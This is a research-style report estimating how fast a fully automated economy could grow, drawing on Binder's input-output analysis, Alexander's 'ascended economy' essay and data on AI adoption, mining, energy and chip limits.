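# Growth by automated resource companies: whether expansion is a dominant strategy and whether institutions can steer it

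## The claim, its origin and the terms needed to test it

An automated resource company is one in which machines do the extraction, production and management, and which reinvests its output in more capacity. It would dig ore, turn it into metal, build robots and factories from the metal, and send the new robots to dig more ore, with little or no human labour. No such company exists as of December 2026. The idea matters to economists and to people who study the risks of artificial intelligence because such a company could grow without hiring anyone, and a shortage of workers is one limit on how fast ordinary companies grow.

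People often make two claims about automated resource companies together. The first is that expanding is each company's best choice, whatever the others do. The second is that the resulting economy would escape human direction. Either could be true without the other. Even if every company does best by expanding, a government that owns the ore can still decide how much is mined each year, tax the proceeds, or choose who receives the dividends, and the companies will then expand more slowly or for somebody else's benefit. And even if a company loses money by expanding once its rivals have glutted the market, growth could be hard to stop if the companies operate where no regulator reaches, or if their owners no longer understand what the machines are doing. "Steering" here means changing the rate, direction or beneficiaries of growth through law, ownership, taxation or agreement, without necessarily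 stopping it.

### The steel company and the robot company

The worry about control dates back at least to 2016, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about an economy of emulated human minds. In the review he mentioned in passing an "ascended economy" that drifts away from human purposes altogether. Readers objected, so he wrote a longer account, *Ascended Economy?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex.

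Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent eventually buys a car. He then replaces all of these people with machines and software. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots assemble them, a program runs the business, an algorithm-run fund holds the shares, and the customers are trucks that carry raw materials to other similar companies. Each replacement makes sense as a way to raise profits. By the end, the economy is growing by every ordinary measure, but nobody benefits from it.

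The smallest version has two companies. One takes in steel and makes mining robots, which it sells for money or for steel, if the steel is cheap enough. The other uses mining robots to produce steel, which it sells for money or for mining robots on similar terms. They could end up trading with each other and producing ever more steel and robots indefinitely, whether or not anybody else wanted either. Each company follows a fixed trading rule without weighing what a rival might do, so the example involves no strategy. It is therefore an argument about control and has little bearing on the claim about incentives. The AI researcher Andrew Critch later described a fuller version, the "production web", in which automated companies supply one another and need no input from outside.

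Alexander doesn't think the loop is likely, and his reasons are historical. The first companies have to sell to people, because at the start there is nobody else to sell to. The next ones sell to companies that sell to people, and so on up the chain, so every company exists to meet human demand at some remove. Ownership works the same way: a company may belong to a fund that belongs to another fund, but people put in the first money and remain the "stockholders of last resort". (He adds "is this right?" in brackets.)

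Slate Star Codex allows some exceptions of quite different strength. A loop might form by accident, much as two pricing algorithms once bid a book on fly genetics up to more than $20 million. A very rich person might pay to set one up, though Alexander can't see why anyone would want to. Someone might also endow a machine-run charity with a fixed aim, such as supporting mathematical research. He expects that to matter little, since such an entity has only as much influence as its share of the money. But that share might not stay small if the charity reinvested everything while people spent part of their income.

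Drift deserves the most attention of the exceptions. If a hundred layers of companies stand between a raw-material producer and the people it ultimately serves, and each layer is slightly out of line with what the next one wants, the hundredth could be badly out of line. Alexander's example from the human economy is a proposal to build floating platforms midway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. An accidental loop has to be self-sufficient, and a real robot needs many things besides steel. Drift doesn't require self-sufficiency, and it can happen while people still own everything on paper.

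A free-market objection came within weeks. *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) pointed out that the loop needs iron ore, and that robots can't copy themselves without human approval if people own the ore. It added that if robots did manage this using only matter they legally controlled, badly defined property rights would be at fault. This is a good objection to the runaway scenario, and ownership of the inputs is probably the right issue to focus on. The objection works less well against drift, because owners who sell ore at a fair price can approve each shipment without anyone approving the total.

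Alexander is more pessimistic about regulation than about ownership. Companies already look for loopholes in rules that cost them money, or capture the regulators, and he expects machine-run companies to be better at both. His example is a ride-hailing service that exists only as code, takes payment in bitcoin and pays a bounty to anyone who lends it processing power. A government could arrest the programmer and the service would keep running. But a mine is much easier for a government to act against than an app, because it has a known location, needs power lines and roads, and can't move to another country when the law changes. The example therefore applies better to the software that manages a resource company than to the company itself.

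### Four terms and a worked example

To test the claim about incentives, suppose Alexander's two companies merge into one that owns a mine, a steelworks and a robot plant. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The company starts the year with 1,000 robots and produces enough to build 300 more, while 100 of the old ones wear out. If it puts all its output back into robots, it ends the year with 1,200, having grown by 20%. If the owners take half the output for themselves, it builds 150, ends with 1,050 and grows by 5%. The *reinvestment rate* is the share of output spent on maintaining and enlarging capacity, which is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. At one third, the company builds just enough robots to replace those that wear out, so "expanding" means choosing a reinvestment rate above one third.

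A *dominant strategy* is a choice that serves an actor at least as well as any alternative, whatever other actors choose. If a company does better by expanding whether or not its rival expands, then expanding is its dominant strategy.

A *best response* is the choice that serves an actor best given what the others are doing. If a rival is already flooding the steel market, the company's best response may be to stay the same size and pay out its profits.

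A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own choice. If two companies share a market with room for only one expansion, one company expanding while the other stands still is a Nash equilibrium.

A resource is a *common-pool resource* if it is hard to keep people from using it and whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. An aquifer that two mines pump from is an example. An orebody under a single enforceable lease is not, even if several companies want it.

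People often call a strategy "dominant" when they have only shown a Nash equilibrium. If all the companies are expanding and none would gain by stopping alone, that is an equilibrium, but there may be a second one in which they all hold back. In that case, companies that trust one another to hold back have no reason to expand, and the task is to move them from the first equilibrium to the second. If expansion is dominant, trust doesn't help, because a company gains nothing by holding back even when it is certain its rivals will. Somebody then has to change the payoffs, for example with a tax or a quota that carries a penalty.

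The word "serves" also leaves the measure of success unspecified. Expansion is dominant almost by definition if success means the number of robots at the end, but if success means the income that owners can spend, its dominance depends on prices, costs and what everybody else is building.

### How far companies are from this in late 2026

A company meets the definition if machines do its work, including management, and its output goes back into capacity. The definition sets no condition on ownership, so a company with ten thousand human shareholders would count, and the question of control remains open.

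Few companies are close on the first count. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest results of the US Census Bureau's business survey, in which 25.0% of establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months. For firms with at least 250 employees, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) calculates an average of 40.7% over the six surveys to early October. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains why some other figures are much higher. In September 55.9% of businesses in the transaction records of Ramp, a payments company, bought some AI product, and nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey reported regular use at their organisations. The Census Bureau's sample is nationally representative, whereas Ramp's figure covers businesses in its own sample and over a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations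 with revenue above $1 billion.

Even the 25% figure is too high for this report's purpose, because it counts AI use in any part of the business. Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked specifically about AI in producing goods or services. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, showed that 10% of firms reported such use in September 2025, and that the rate was 17.3% two months later, when the Bureau broadened the question. It is unclear how much of the rise since then comes from production. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the NC Department of Commerce, broke down responses collected last winter and found lower use in production, distribution and supply chains than in sales and strategy. It also found that industries built on physical work used AI less than other industries.

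Most firms that use AI also delegate little work to it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on the same winter survey, found that 57% of AI-using firms had put it into three or fewer business functions, that 66% used it solely to augment workers' tasks, and that 2% of firms had made AI-related job cuts. The NC Department of Commerce reports that 10.1% of AI-using businesses nationwide had replaced any employee task with it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. These surveys are decent evidence of how firms were organised last winter, but they are most of a year old and the models have improved a lot since, so they are poor evidence of what a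 determined firm could automate now.

Mining is further along in one task, driving haul trucks. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. The total includes trucks that are only "autonomous-ready", so the number running without drivers is smaller, by an unknown amount. The total has still grown fast. *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) gives 2,080 trucks for mid-2024 and 3,832 for July 2025, and a forecast of nearly 5,000 by 2030, which the industry has passed four years early. Nearly all the latest growth is in China. Singh's 2025 total includes 2,090 trucks there, so if the two counts cover the same kinds of truck, the rest of the world added only about 100 in a year.

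Automated machines are still a small share of the equipment in the world's mines. Robarts (2025), in *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, put autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely driven machines at 4.2% of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders, up from under 1% in 2020. Ten mines held 30% of these machines. But a single well-equipped site can move a lot of material with them. At Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, a converted fleet of 78 driverless trucks has moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Mining companies are starting to automate drilling too. Rio Tinto runs 40 autonomous drills and more than 130 autonomous trucks in Western Australia's Pilbara region, as Charles Pitts reports in the trade publication Skillings. In September, the equipment maker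 Sandvik unveiled a concept drill with no cabin and a robotic arm that changes its own bits.

People still do a good deal of work around these machines. Skillings' list of requirements for driverless underground haulage includes maintenance, procedures for staff access and emergency stops, and digital maps that someone must update as the tunnels advance.

There is less to report on the second count, turning output into capacity. Mines with driverless trucks still buy the trucks, and six manufacturers supply over 90% of those whose brand GlobalData could identify. Factories have also been slow to automate. Goldschlag's figures show that 12% of US manufacturing establishments used robots in 2021, sixty years after the first industrial robot was put into use. The AI industry itself relies on human labour to expand. Lichtenberg reports an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that construction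 employment tied to data centres has run 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022, compared with 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023.

So both claims concern companies that nobody has yet built, and a judge has to work from models, incentives and the record of comparable industries. The questions come in this order, since the early answers limit the later ones:

1. How fast could an economy of automated resource companies grow if all its output went back into capacity? The answer sets how much time institutions would have.
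2. What would hold growth below that rate, whether ore, energy, building time or a lack of customers?
3. Is expansion a dominant strategy, or only a best response to rivals who are already expanding?
4. If some companies hold back, do the faster growers displace them? This could happen even if no company was reasoning about its rivals at all.
5. Who would hold control: the owners, governments, or the machines that manage the companies?
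6. How well have governments steered oil, fisheries and powerful companies, and what have agreements between countries added?
7. Which means of steering suits the answers so far, and how early does it have to be in place?

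## Estimating how fast an automated economy could grow

In an economy without workers, growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. Three numbers are enough for a first estimate: what a set of machines produces in a year, what it costs to copy the set, and how fast the set wears out.

### A company that makes everything from steel

In this example, steel is the only material needed by the company that owns a mine, a steelworks and a robot plant. One robot and its share of the mine and steelworks make up a set. Each set produces 3 tonnes of steel a year, and building another takes 4 tonnes. Each year 5% of the sets wear out. These numbers are invented, like those used to introduce the reinvestment rate, but they describe a faster-growing company so that the result is close to the published estimates.

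If the company turns all its steel into new sets, each set produces three-quarters of another set in a year. After subtracting wear, the growth rate is

3/4 − 0.05 = 0.70 a year

This rate is continuous because new sets start work at once and help build later ones within the same year. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate, or 0.99 years. A company that switched on its new sets only on 1 January each year would grow by 70% a year and take nearly 16 months to double, so even short delays matter when growth is this fast.

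If the owners take half the steel, the growth rate is 3/8 − 0.05 = 0.325 a year and doubling takes 2.1 years. Growth falls by slightly more than half because the machines still wear out at the same rate. If the company reinvests only a fifteenth of its output, it can replace worn-out machines but cannot grow.

The growth rate in this calculation doesn't depend on the company's size, so ten sets double as quickly as ten million. The calculation also leaves out the price of steel, demand for it, and any shortage of ore or energy. The growth rate does depend heavily on how many hours the machines run. If the same set ran for twice as many hours and yielded 6 tonnes, the growth rate would be 1.45 and the company would double in under six months.

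Trammell and Korinek (2023) give the same formula in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic growth models: capital grows at the saving rate times the productivity of capital, minus depreciation. They interpret that productivity as the number of machines a machine can build per year, which is 3/4 for the steel company. Ordinary economies don't grow this way because a second lathe is of little use without a second machinist. Once machines can replace the machinist, capital can keep multiplying even if the machines never improve.

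### From one material to many industries

A real robot needs copper, motors, chips and electricity as well as steel, and every supplier needs machines of its own. To see how adding one more industry changes the steel company's growth, suppose that some sets have to work in the robot plant, where one set can assemble 1.5 new sets a year. Building one new set a year now takes 4/3 sets in the mine and mill to make the steel and 2/3 of a set in the plant, or two sets in all. Each set therefore accounts for half a new set a year, and the growth rate drops to 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45.

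The company can reach 0.45 only if it has two sets in the mine and mill for every one in the plant. If it had nine for every one, unused steel would pile up and the company would grow at only 0.10. With several industries, the calculation therefore has to find both the highest growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

The raw material for doing this with a whole country is an input-output table, a record of what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. To find the top speed, one needs three grids of numbers, each with a row for every good and a column for every industry:

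- *A* holds the inputs that an industry uses up, such as the dollars of steel in each dollar of cars.
- *K* holds the capital an industry must have in place, such as the dollars of machine tools behind each dollar of cars made per year.
- *D* holds the replacements, such as the dollars of machine tools that wear out each year per dollar of cars.

Write *x* for the list of every industry's output and *I* for the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then

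(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gKx*

The left side is what remains of each good after the economy has kept itself running and replaced its worn-out equipment. The right side is the new equipment it needs to grow at rate *g*. Only one growth rate solves the equation with a positive output from every industry. This rate, called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output and its techniques do not change. The matching *x* is the mix of industries that sustains it. For the steel company with a separate robot plant, *g* is 0.45 and *x* is the two-to-one mix.

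### The estimate for the United States

Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, solved this equation for the American economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that robots and AI can do all the work people now do and that nothing else about production changes, so a steel mill uses as much ore, power and machinery per tonne as it does today. In May 2026 he revised the costs of robots and computing to make them more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately. The figures here are the revised ones.

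The latest US tables with enough detail are for 2017 and cover 402 industries. Binder uses the 398 that have a matching product category. He takes figures for each industry's equipment and buildings from the government's fixed-asset accounts. Private firms also depend on public roads, water systems and power utilities, so he adds these, raising the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. If labour cost nothing and plants kept their present hours, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years.

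Today's economy takes decades to double. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that a fully automated economy could grow much faster because it could reinvest more of its output. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost.) Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be nobody to staff them, whereas a fully automated economy could also build the machines to staff them.

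The table gives Binder's growth rates per year, with each row adding one more cost to the rows above it.

| | Current operation | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
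| With part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The columns differ in how fully plants use their equipment. "Full production" means no machines sit idle during the shifts a plant already runs. "Emergency" means running day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance and tool changes. The last column allows no stops, which is impossible because equipment has to cool and cutting tools wear out. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. He assumes that machines wear out with age, not use. If wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour rate would be about 0.025 lower in the emergency column and 0.09 lower in the last one.

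Labour is not free, because somebody has to build the robots and the computers that run them. Binder prices a mass-produced humanoid body at $30,000. It works nearly every hour of the year, so it replaces about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in about six weeks. Humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but firms make them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering, and the parts resemble those of a car. For the computing, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a quadrillion operations a second could plausibly match a human brain. On that basis, a server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers and costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

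These costs lower growth only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.79 in the emergency column. Binder also ran a pessimistic case in which robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. Growth then falls to 0.46 at emergency use and 0.33 at current use, which means doubling in 1.5 or 2.1 years. Binder wrote in his August essay that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect the growth rate, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of about 40%. Growth would still be very fast, but Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so the requirement could be well above the pessimistic case.

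The fastest-growing economy has a very different mix of industries from the present one. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robot manufacturing is only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Binder warns against taking the shares literally, since prices would change as the economy changed, but the direction of the shift is clear enough. Most of the work of copying an industrial economy is making buildings, metal and machine tools.

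The result doesn't depend much on the choice of country. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich economies, using coarser data that divide each economy into 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures have obvious problems, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The rate for the United States is also 0.54 with these data, compared with 0.61 with the detailed data.

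### Delays and consumption

The third row of the table is a rough allowance for poorer ore and for replacing fossil fuels. The fourth accounts for construction time, because a factory being built ties up steel and machines that could have been making more steel and machines. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year wait adds only about 10% to the cost of capital. But if the whole economy doubles every ten months, the same wait means forgoing more than two doublings.

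The steel company example shows how to include this delay. Suppose a new set starts work half a year after the company commits the steel to it. The sets starting work now come from the steel output of half a year ago, when the company was smaller. How much smaller depends on the growth rate, so the growth rate appears on both sides of the equation, and one finds it by trial and error. It comes to about 0.53 instead of 0.70. With a delay of a full year, it is about 0.44, and doubling takes 19 months.

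Binder does the same for all 398 industries. He allows an average of one month for equipment to arrive and start working, and six months for buildings. Since a builder commits materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a building that takes a year. A year is reasonable for today and probably cautious for robot crews working around the clock. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. With these delays, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency use and in about nine months with no downtime. If buildings took four years, an average delay of two years, the emergency growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 before any allowance for mining.

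The estimates so far assume no consumption. For the last row, Binder uses the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The planner's growth rate is the von Neumann rate minus a discount for impatience and risk, all divided by a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Studies put that measure between about 1 and 2. Binder gets doubling times of 2.2 years at emergency use and 1.2 years with no downtime, which fit a value of 1.5 and a discount of about 10% a year.

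This row is the least certain because it describes what owners and governments would choose, not what machines can do. The 10% discount is high for ordinary economics, but it makes sense if people think a catastrophe might wipe out their investment. In the simpler version in Binder's essay, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, and so does the flow of goods to people. The steel company that reinvests half takes about 26 months, partly because the reinvested half also has to cover wear.

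### How far to trust the number

Some of the simplifications make the estimate too low. For example, Binder's main calculation still includes building the offices, canteens and driver's cabs that factories need only for human workers.

Other simplifications probably make the estimate too high. The fixed-asset accounts record equipment at its depreciated value, but a ten-year-old press might be worth half its original price and still stamp nearly as many parts as a new one. An economy that doubles every year has almost no old equipment, so it would have to pay full price for nearly all its capacity, and the calculation may understate that cost. The accounts also cover only about 70 groups of industries, so each detailed industry is assigned the average for its group.

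None of this seems large enough to lengthen the doubling time from one year to twenty. Growth would return to ordinary rates only if production needed many times more capital per unit of output, or some essential input that the economy can't multiply. The agreement across countries gives some confidence in the data but less in the method, because every country's figure assumes that doubling all the inputs doubles the output.

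Full automation is the most important assumption. Binder acknowledges that people who expect slow growth are in effect expecting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it to the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but do very little to establish how likely one is. That is a fair reading, because the von Neumann rate is an upper limit on growth, and an economy can grow much more slowly.

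### When technology improves

Binder's main estimate holds techniques fixed. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* relaxes this assumption by letting producers choose again among current and past techniques, but it allows no new inventions. Today's techniques suit a world of expensive labour and cheap capital, and full automation would reverse those relative prices.

Binder is most confident about removing whatever exists only because people do the work, mainly office space and staff administration. With the fastest demonstrated building times, this change alone raises growth at emergency use to 0.88 a year. He then adds better management of average plants, cheaper machines that don't last as long, and a shift towards more robots and less heavy equipment, which raises growth to about 1.3 to 1.4 a year. Short-lived machines make sense because, in an economy that doubles every year,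 a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the economy for nearly all its life.

More surprisingly, using older techniques also raises the growth rate. On the same free-labour calculation, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Most manufacturing progress since then has replaced workers with machinery. In Binder's example, a 1947 steel mill might employ fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it ties up less capital per tonne of steel, and capital is what is scarce once labour is cheap. Binder chose the cheapest method for each of 97 comparable goods from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with most of the earlier changes, this gives a growth rate of 1.7 to 1.8 a year. His overall central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, or doubling in four to eight months. The upper half of that range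 depends on comparing goods across seventy years by their inflation-adjusted value, so the lower half deserves more weight.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought had already described a sequence that goes from present technology to much better technology. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide it into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, who become more productive. Physical output could rise tenfold within a few years.
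2. Robots replace the human workers and run factories that build more robot factories. With current physical technology, these could copy themselves about once a year.
3. Very small machines build things from the bottom up, and could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The first stage has no counterpart in Binder's work. If the tenfold rise took five years, output would double about every 18 months, nearly as fast as in the robot economy. This growth would eventually have to stop, because the number of workers stays the same and better instructions can only raise each worker's output so far. The second stage holds physical technology fixed and agrees with Binder's estimate. The third requires inventions, and the case for it rests partly on an analogy with biology. Living cells show that small things can copy themselves quickly, but not that a small machine could also build a power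 station.

An engineer who commented on the third part of Binder's series makes a related argument that doesn't rely on exotic technology. He argues that many industrial processes run five times faster if everything is five times smaller, and estimates that a miniature self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks. He acknowledges that some processes, including ovens and electric motors, don't scale this way. This is one person's rough calculation, but it is a useful reminder that a one-year doubling time is not a physical limit.

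All these estimates follow an earlier model by Robin Hanson, whose book on emulated minds prompted Alexander's remark about an ascended economy. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) adapts a standard growth model so that computers do human jobs once they become cheap enough. It assumes that computer prices halve every two years and that other technology improves by 1% a year. In the model, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years before computers can replace workers. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year and doubles in 18 months. If people keep some jobs, with a weight in production of 5% instead of the original 25%, doubling takes 27 months.

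Binder cites Hanson's result as being in line with his own, but the similarity between Hanson's 18 months and Binder's figures is weak support for either, because the two results have different causes. Hanson assumed that doubling every input less than doubles output, so his economy can't grow quickly just by copying itself. It grows quickly because computers keep getting cheaper. Holding the price of computers constant in his equation brings growth after automation back down to about 4.3% a year, and holding all technology constant brings it to zero. Unlike Binder, Hanson also assumed that new capital appears instantly and never wears out.

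Trammell and Korinek show that if machines improve as they are copied, so that the number of machines each one can build per year keeps rising, growth no longer has a fixed doubling time. The robots might double in the first year and triple in the second. For the steel company, this would mean getting more than 3 tonnes from each set, or copying a set with less than 4. If a set came to need only 2 tonnes, the growth rate would rise from 0.70 to 1.45. The fixed-technology estimate is a sensible baseline for anyone who expects full automation, because it requires no guess about what machines might invent, but it is not an upper limit.

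### The slower start from today's economy

All these growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops, houses and offices, and it makes few machine tools and hardly any robots. It is unbalanced in the same way as the steel company with nine sets in the mine for every one in the robot plant.

Binder modelled the change with the 2017 tables simplified to 71 industries. Each year a planner decides which industries to enlarge, while people keep consuming at least as much as they do now. Machinery and metals start so small that they double within months. Electricity grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Since every other industry uses electricity, Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. Electricity output doubles in about four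 years and again in another two, by which time the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix of industries.

The four-year estimate depends on a few assumptions. With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, electricity doubles in 2.4 years. With a half-year delay and a saving rate of 50%, it takes 4.3 years, and with a one-year delay and a saving rate of 30%, close to seven. If plants kept their present hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even without construction delays. Saving more than about 70% of output hardly speeds up growth, because the limit is then how quickly the machinery and construction industries can expand.

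The speed of growth depends little on how much money investors put in at the start. In a simpler version of the model, investors divert part of national output into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything. If they divert 13%, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve, because a sector that starts 130 times smaller needs about seven more doublings to catch up, and each takes about a year. Reluctant investors would therefore delay the process by years rather than decades, as long as somebody kept reinvesting.

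These estimates all measure time from the point when machines can do every job in the supply chain, and firms in 2026 are far from that. Binder says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A real economy would also automate some industries well before others. That could shorten the later transition, since part of the machinery would already be in place, or the last few industries to automate could delay the rest.

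Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at the start. Physical goods would then become more expensive in the short run, so people living through this period might not see it as one of abundance, and factories may even hire more people. The first visible sign would be a boom in machine tools, metals and building work, while growth in the electricity supply had barely begun to speed up.

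## Checking what could slow that growth

A doubling time of about a year assumes that ore, energy and chips remain available, that machines can do every job, and that somebody can pay for the expansion and wants the result. Any of these assumptions could fail. Some failures would slow growth from the start. Others would have no effect until the economy reached a certain size, and would then stop growth with less warning.

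### Poorer ore

Mining companies tend to dig the richest deposits first. As the ore gets poorer, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal, which takes more trucks and mills. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates this increase for each metal, assuming that ore with half the metal content takes twice the equipment.

Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would mean mining about as much again. The average ore now contains 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. By the end of that doubling, the ore being mined would contain 0.37%, and each tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much equipment to produce as it does today. The table gives the equipment multiplier for other metals.

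| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (magnets for hot motors) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium (some hydrogen plants) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Even the large multipliers hardly affect growth, because mining is only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital and most of the metal is iron. Binder estimates that all the metals together reduce growth of 0.79 a year by about 0.02. The steel company loses little growth for the same reason. If 4% of the steel in each set goes into the mine, and poorer ore doubles that amount, a set takes 4.16 tonnes instead of 4 and growth falls from 0.70 to 0.67.

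But the copper figure for a tenfold economy looks too optimistic. At today's rate of use, that economy would need another 7.2 billion tonnes, and estimates of the world's copper, including undiscovered deposits, come to only 5 or 6 billion. Below a grade of about 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals instead of forming grains of their own, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder proposes using aluminium instead, which is abundant and already carries the current in most overhead power lines. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger, which seems good enough for most purposes.

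In the comments under *The Industrial Explosion*, one participant argued that raw materials have never held growth back, so sceptics should explain why they would start now. Another wanted numbers, and pointed out that the economy has grown by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 in the past ten thousand years. That record is good evidence about the next tenfold increase but much weaker evidence about the next thousandfold increase. I worry more about time than about ore grade, because the multipliers measure how much equipment a mine needs, not how long it takes to find a deposit and get permission to dig.

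### Oil and electricity

Oil is a tighter limit than metal because it is burned. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used to date, or about 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists now. Two doublings of that capital would mean building three times today's stock, which would take 1,500 billion barrels, or nearly all the remaining oil, even if none were used as road fuel. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

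Running everything on electricity instead slows growth, because solar farms and nuclear plants tie up more equipment per unit of energy than today's fossil fuel supply does. If plants run day and night and there are no construction delays, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or to 0.50 with nuclear power, both at projected 2030 costs. At 2023 costs, the solar figure is 0.37.

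The *energy payback time* helps to explain the drop. It is how long a power source takes to generate as much energy as it took to build, and for today's large solar farms it is about a year. Even if these farms used all their energy to make more solar farms, their growth rate could not exceed 1.0 a year, and any energy that goes into steelworks and robots would slow them further. Much thinner panels, designed to last one year instead of twenty-five, might recover the energy used to make them within weeks, but they rely on types of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale.

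Binder's summary figures may be too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. He accounts for both poorer ore and the switch to renewables by doubling the capital that mining and drilling require, which lowers growth only to 0.70. If growth before delays is 0.45 instead, a rough calculation with the same construction delays gives 0.40, so doubling takes 21 months instead of 14. Binder reached a similar conclusion in his August essay, which estimated that an electrified economy at today's costs would double in closer to two years than one. Even that estimate may be too optimistic about solar power, because it assumes that steelworks run around the clock, and four hours of battery storage won't power them through the night.

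### Chips

Robots and automated managers also need computing. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

Dylan Patel, whose firm SemiAnalysis tracks the chip industry, estimated in a March 2026 interview how much computing ASML's EUV machines allow. ASML could make about 70 a year at the time, and he expected a little over 100 a year by 2030. Adding these to the 250 to 300 already in factories gives about 700 by the end of the decade. A gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips takes roughly 2 million passes through an EUV machine. Each machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives some 590,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines. The 700 machines could then supply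 chips for 200 gigawatts of new data centres a year, if none were used to make phone or laptop chips.

Whether 200 gigawatts of chips a year would limit growth depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker, and much of the dispute about chips is about that number. The server that Binder expects to replace 130 workers draws about 12 kilowatts. At that rate, one year's chips would replace about 2.2 billion workers, and chip production would hardly limit growth. If replacing a worker takes a hundred times as much computing, which is about the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, one year's chips would replace only 22 million, and chips could easily be the tightest limit.

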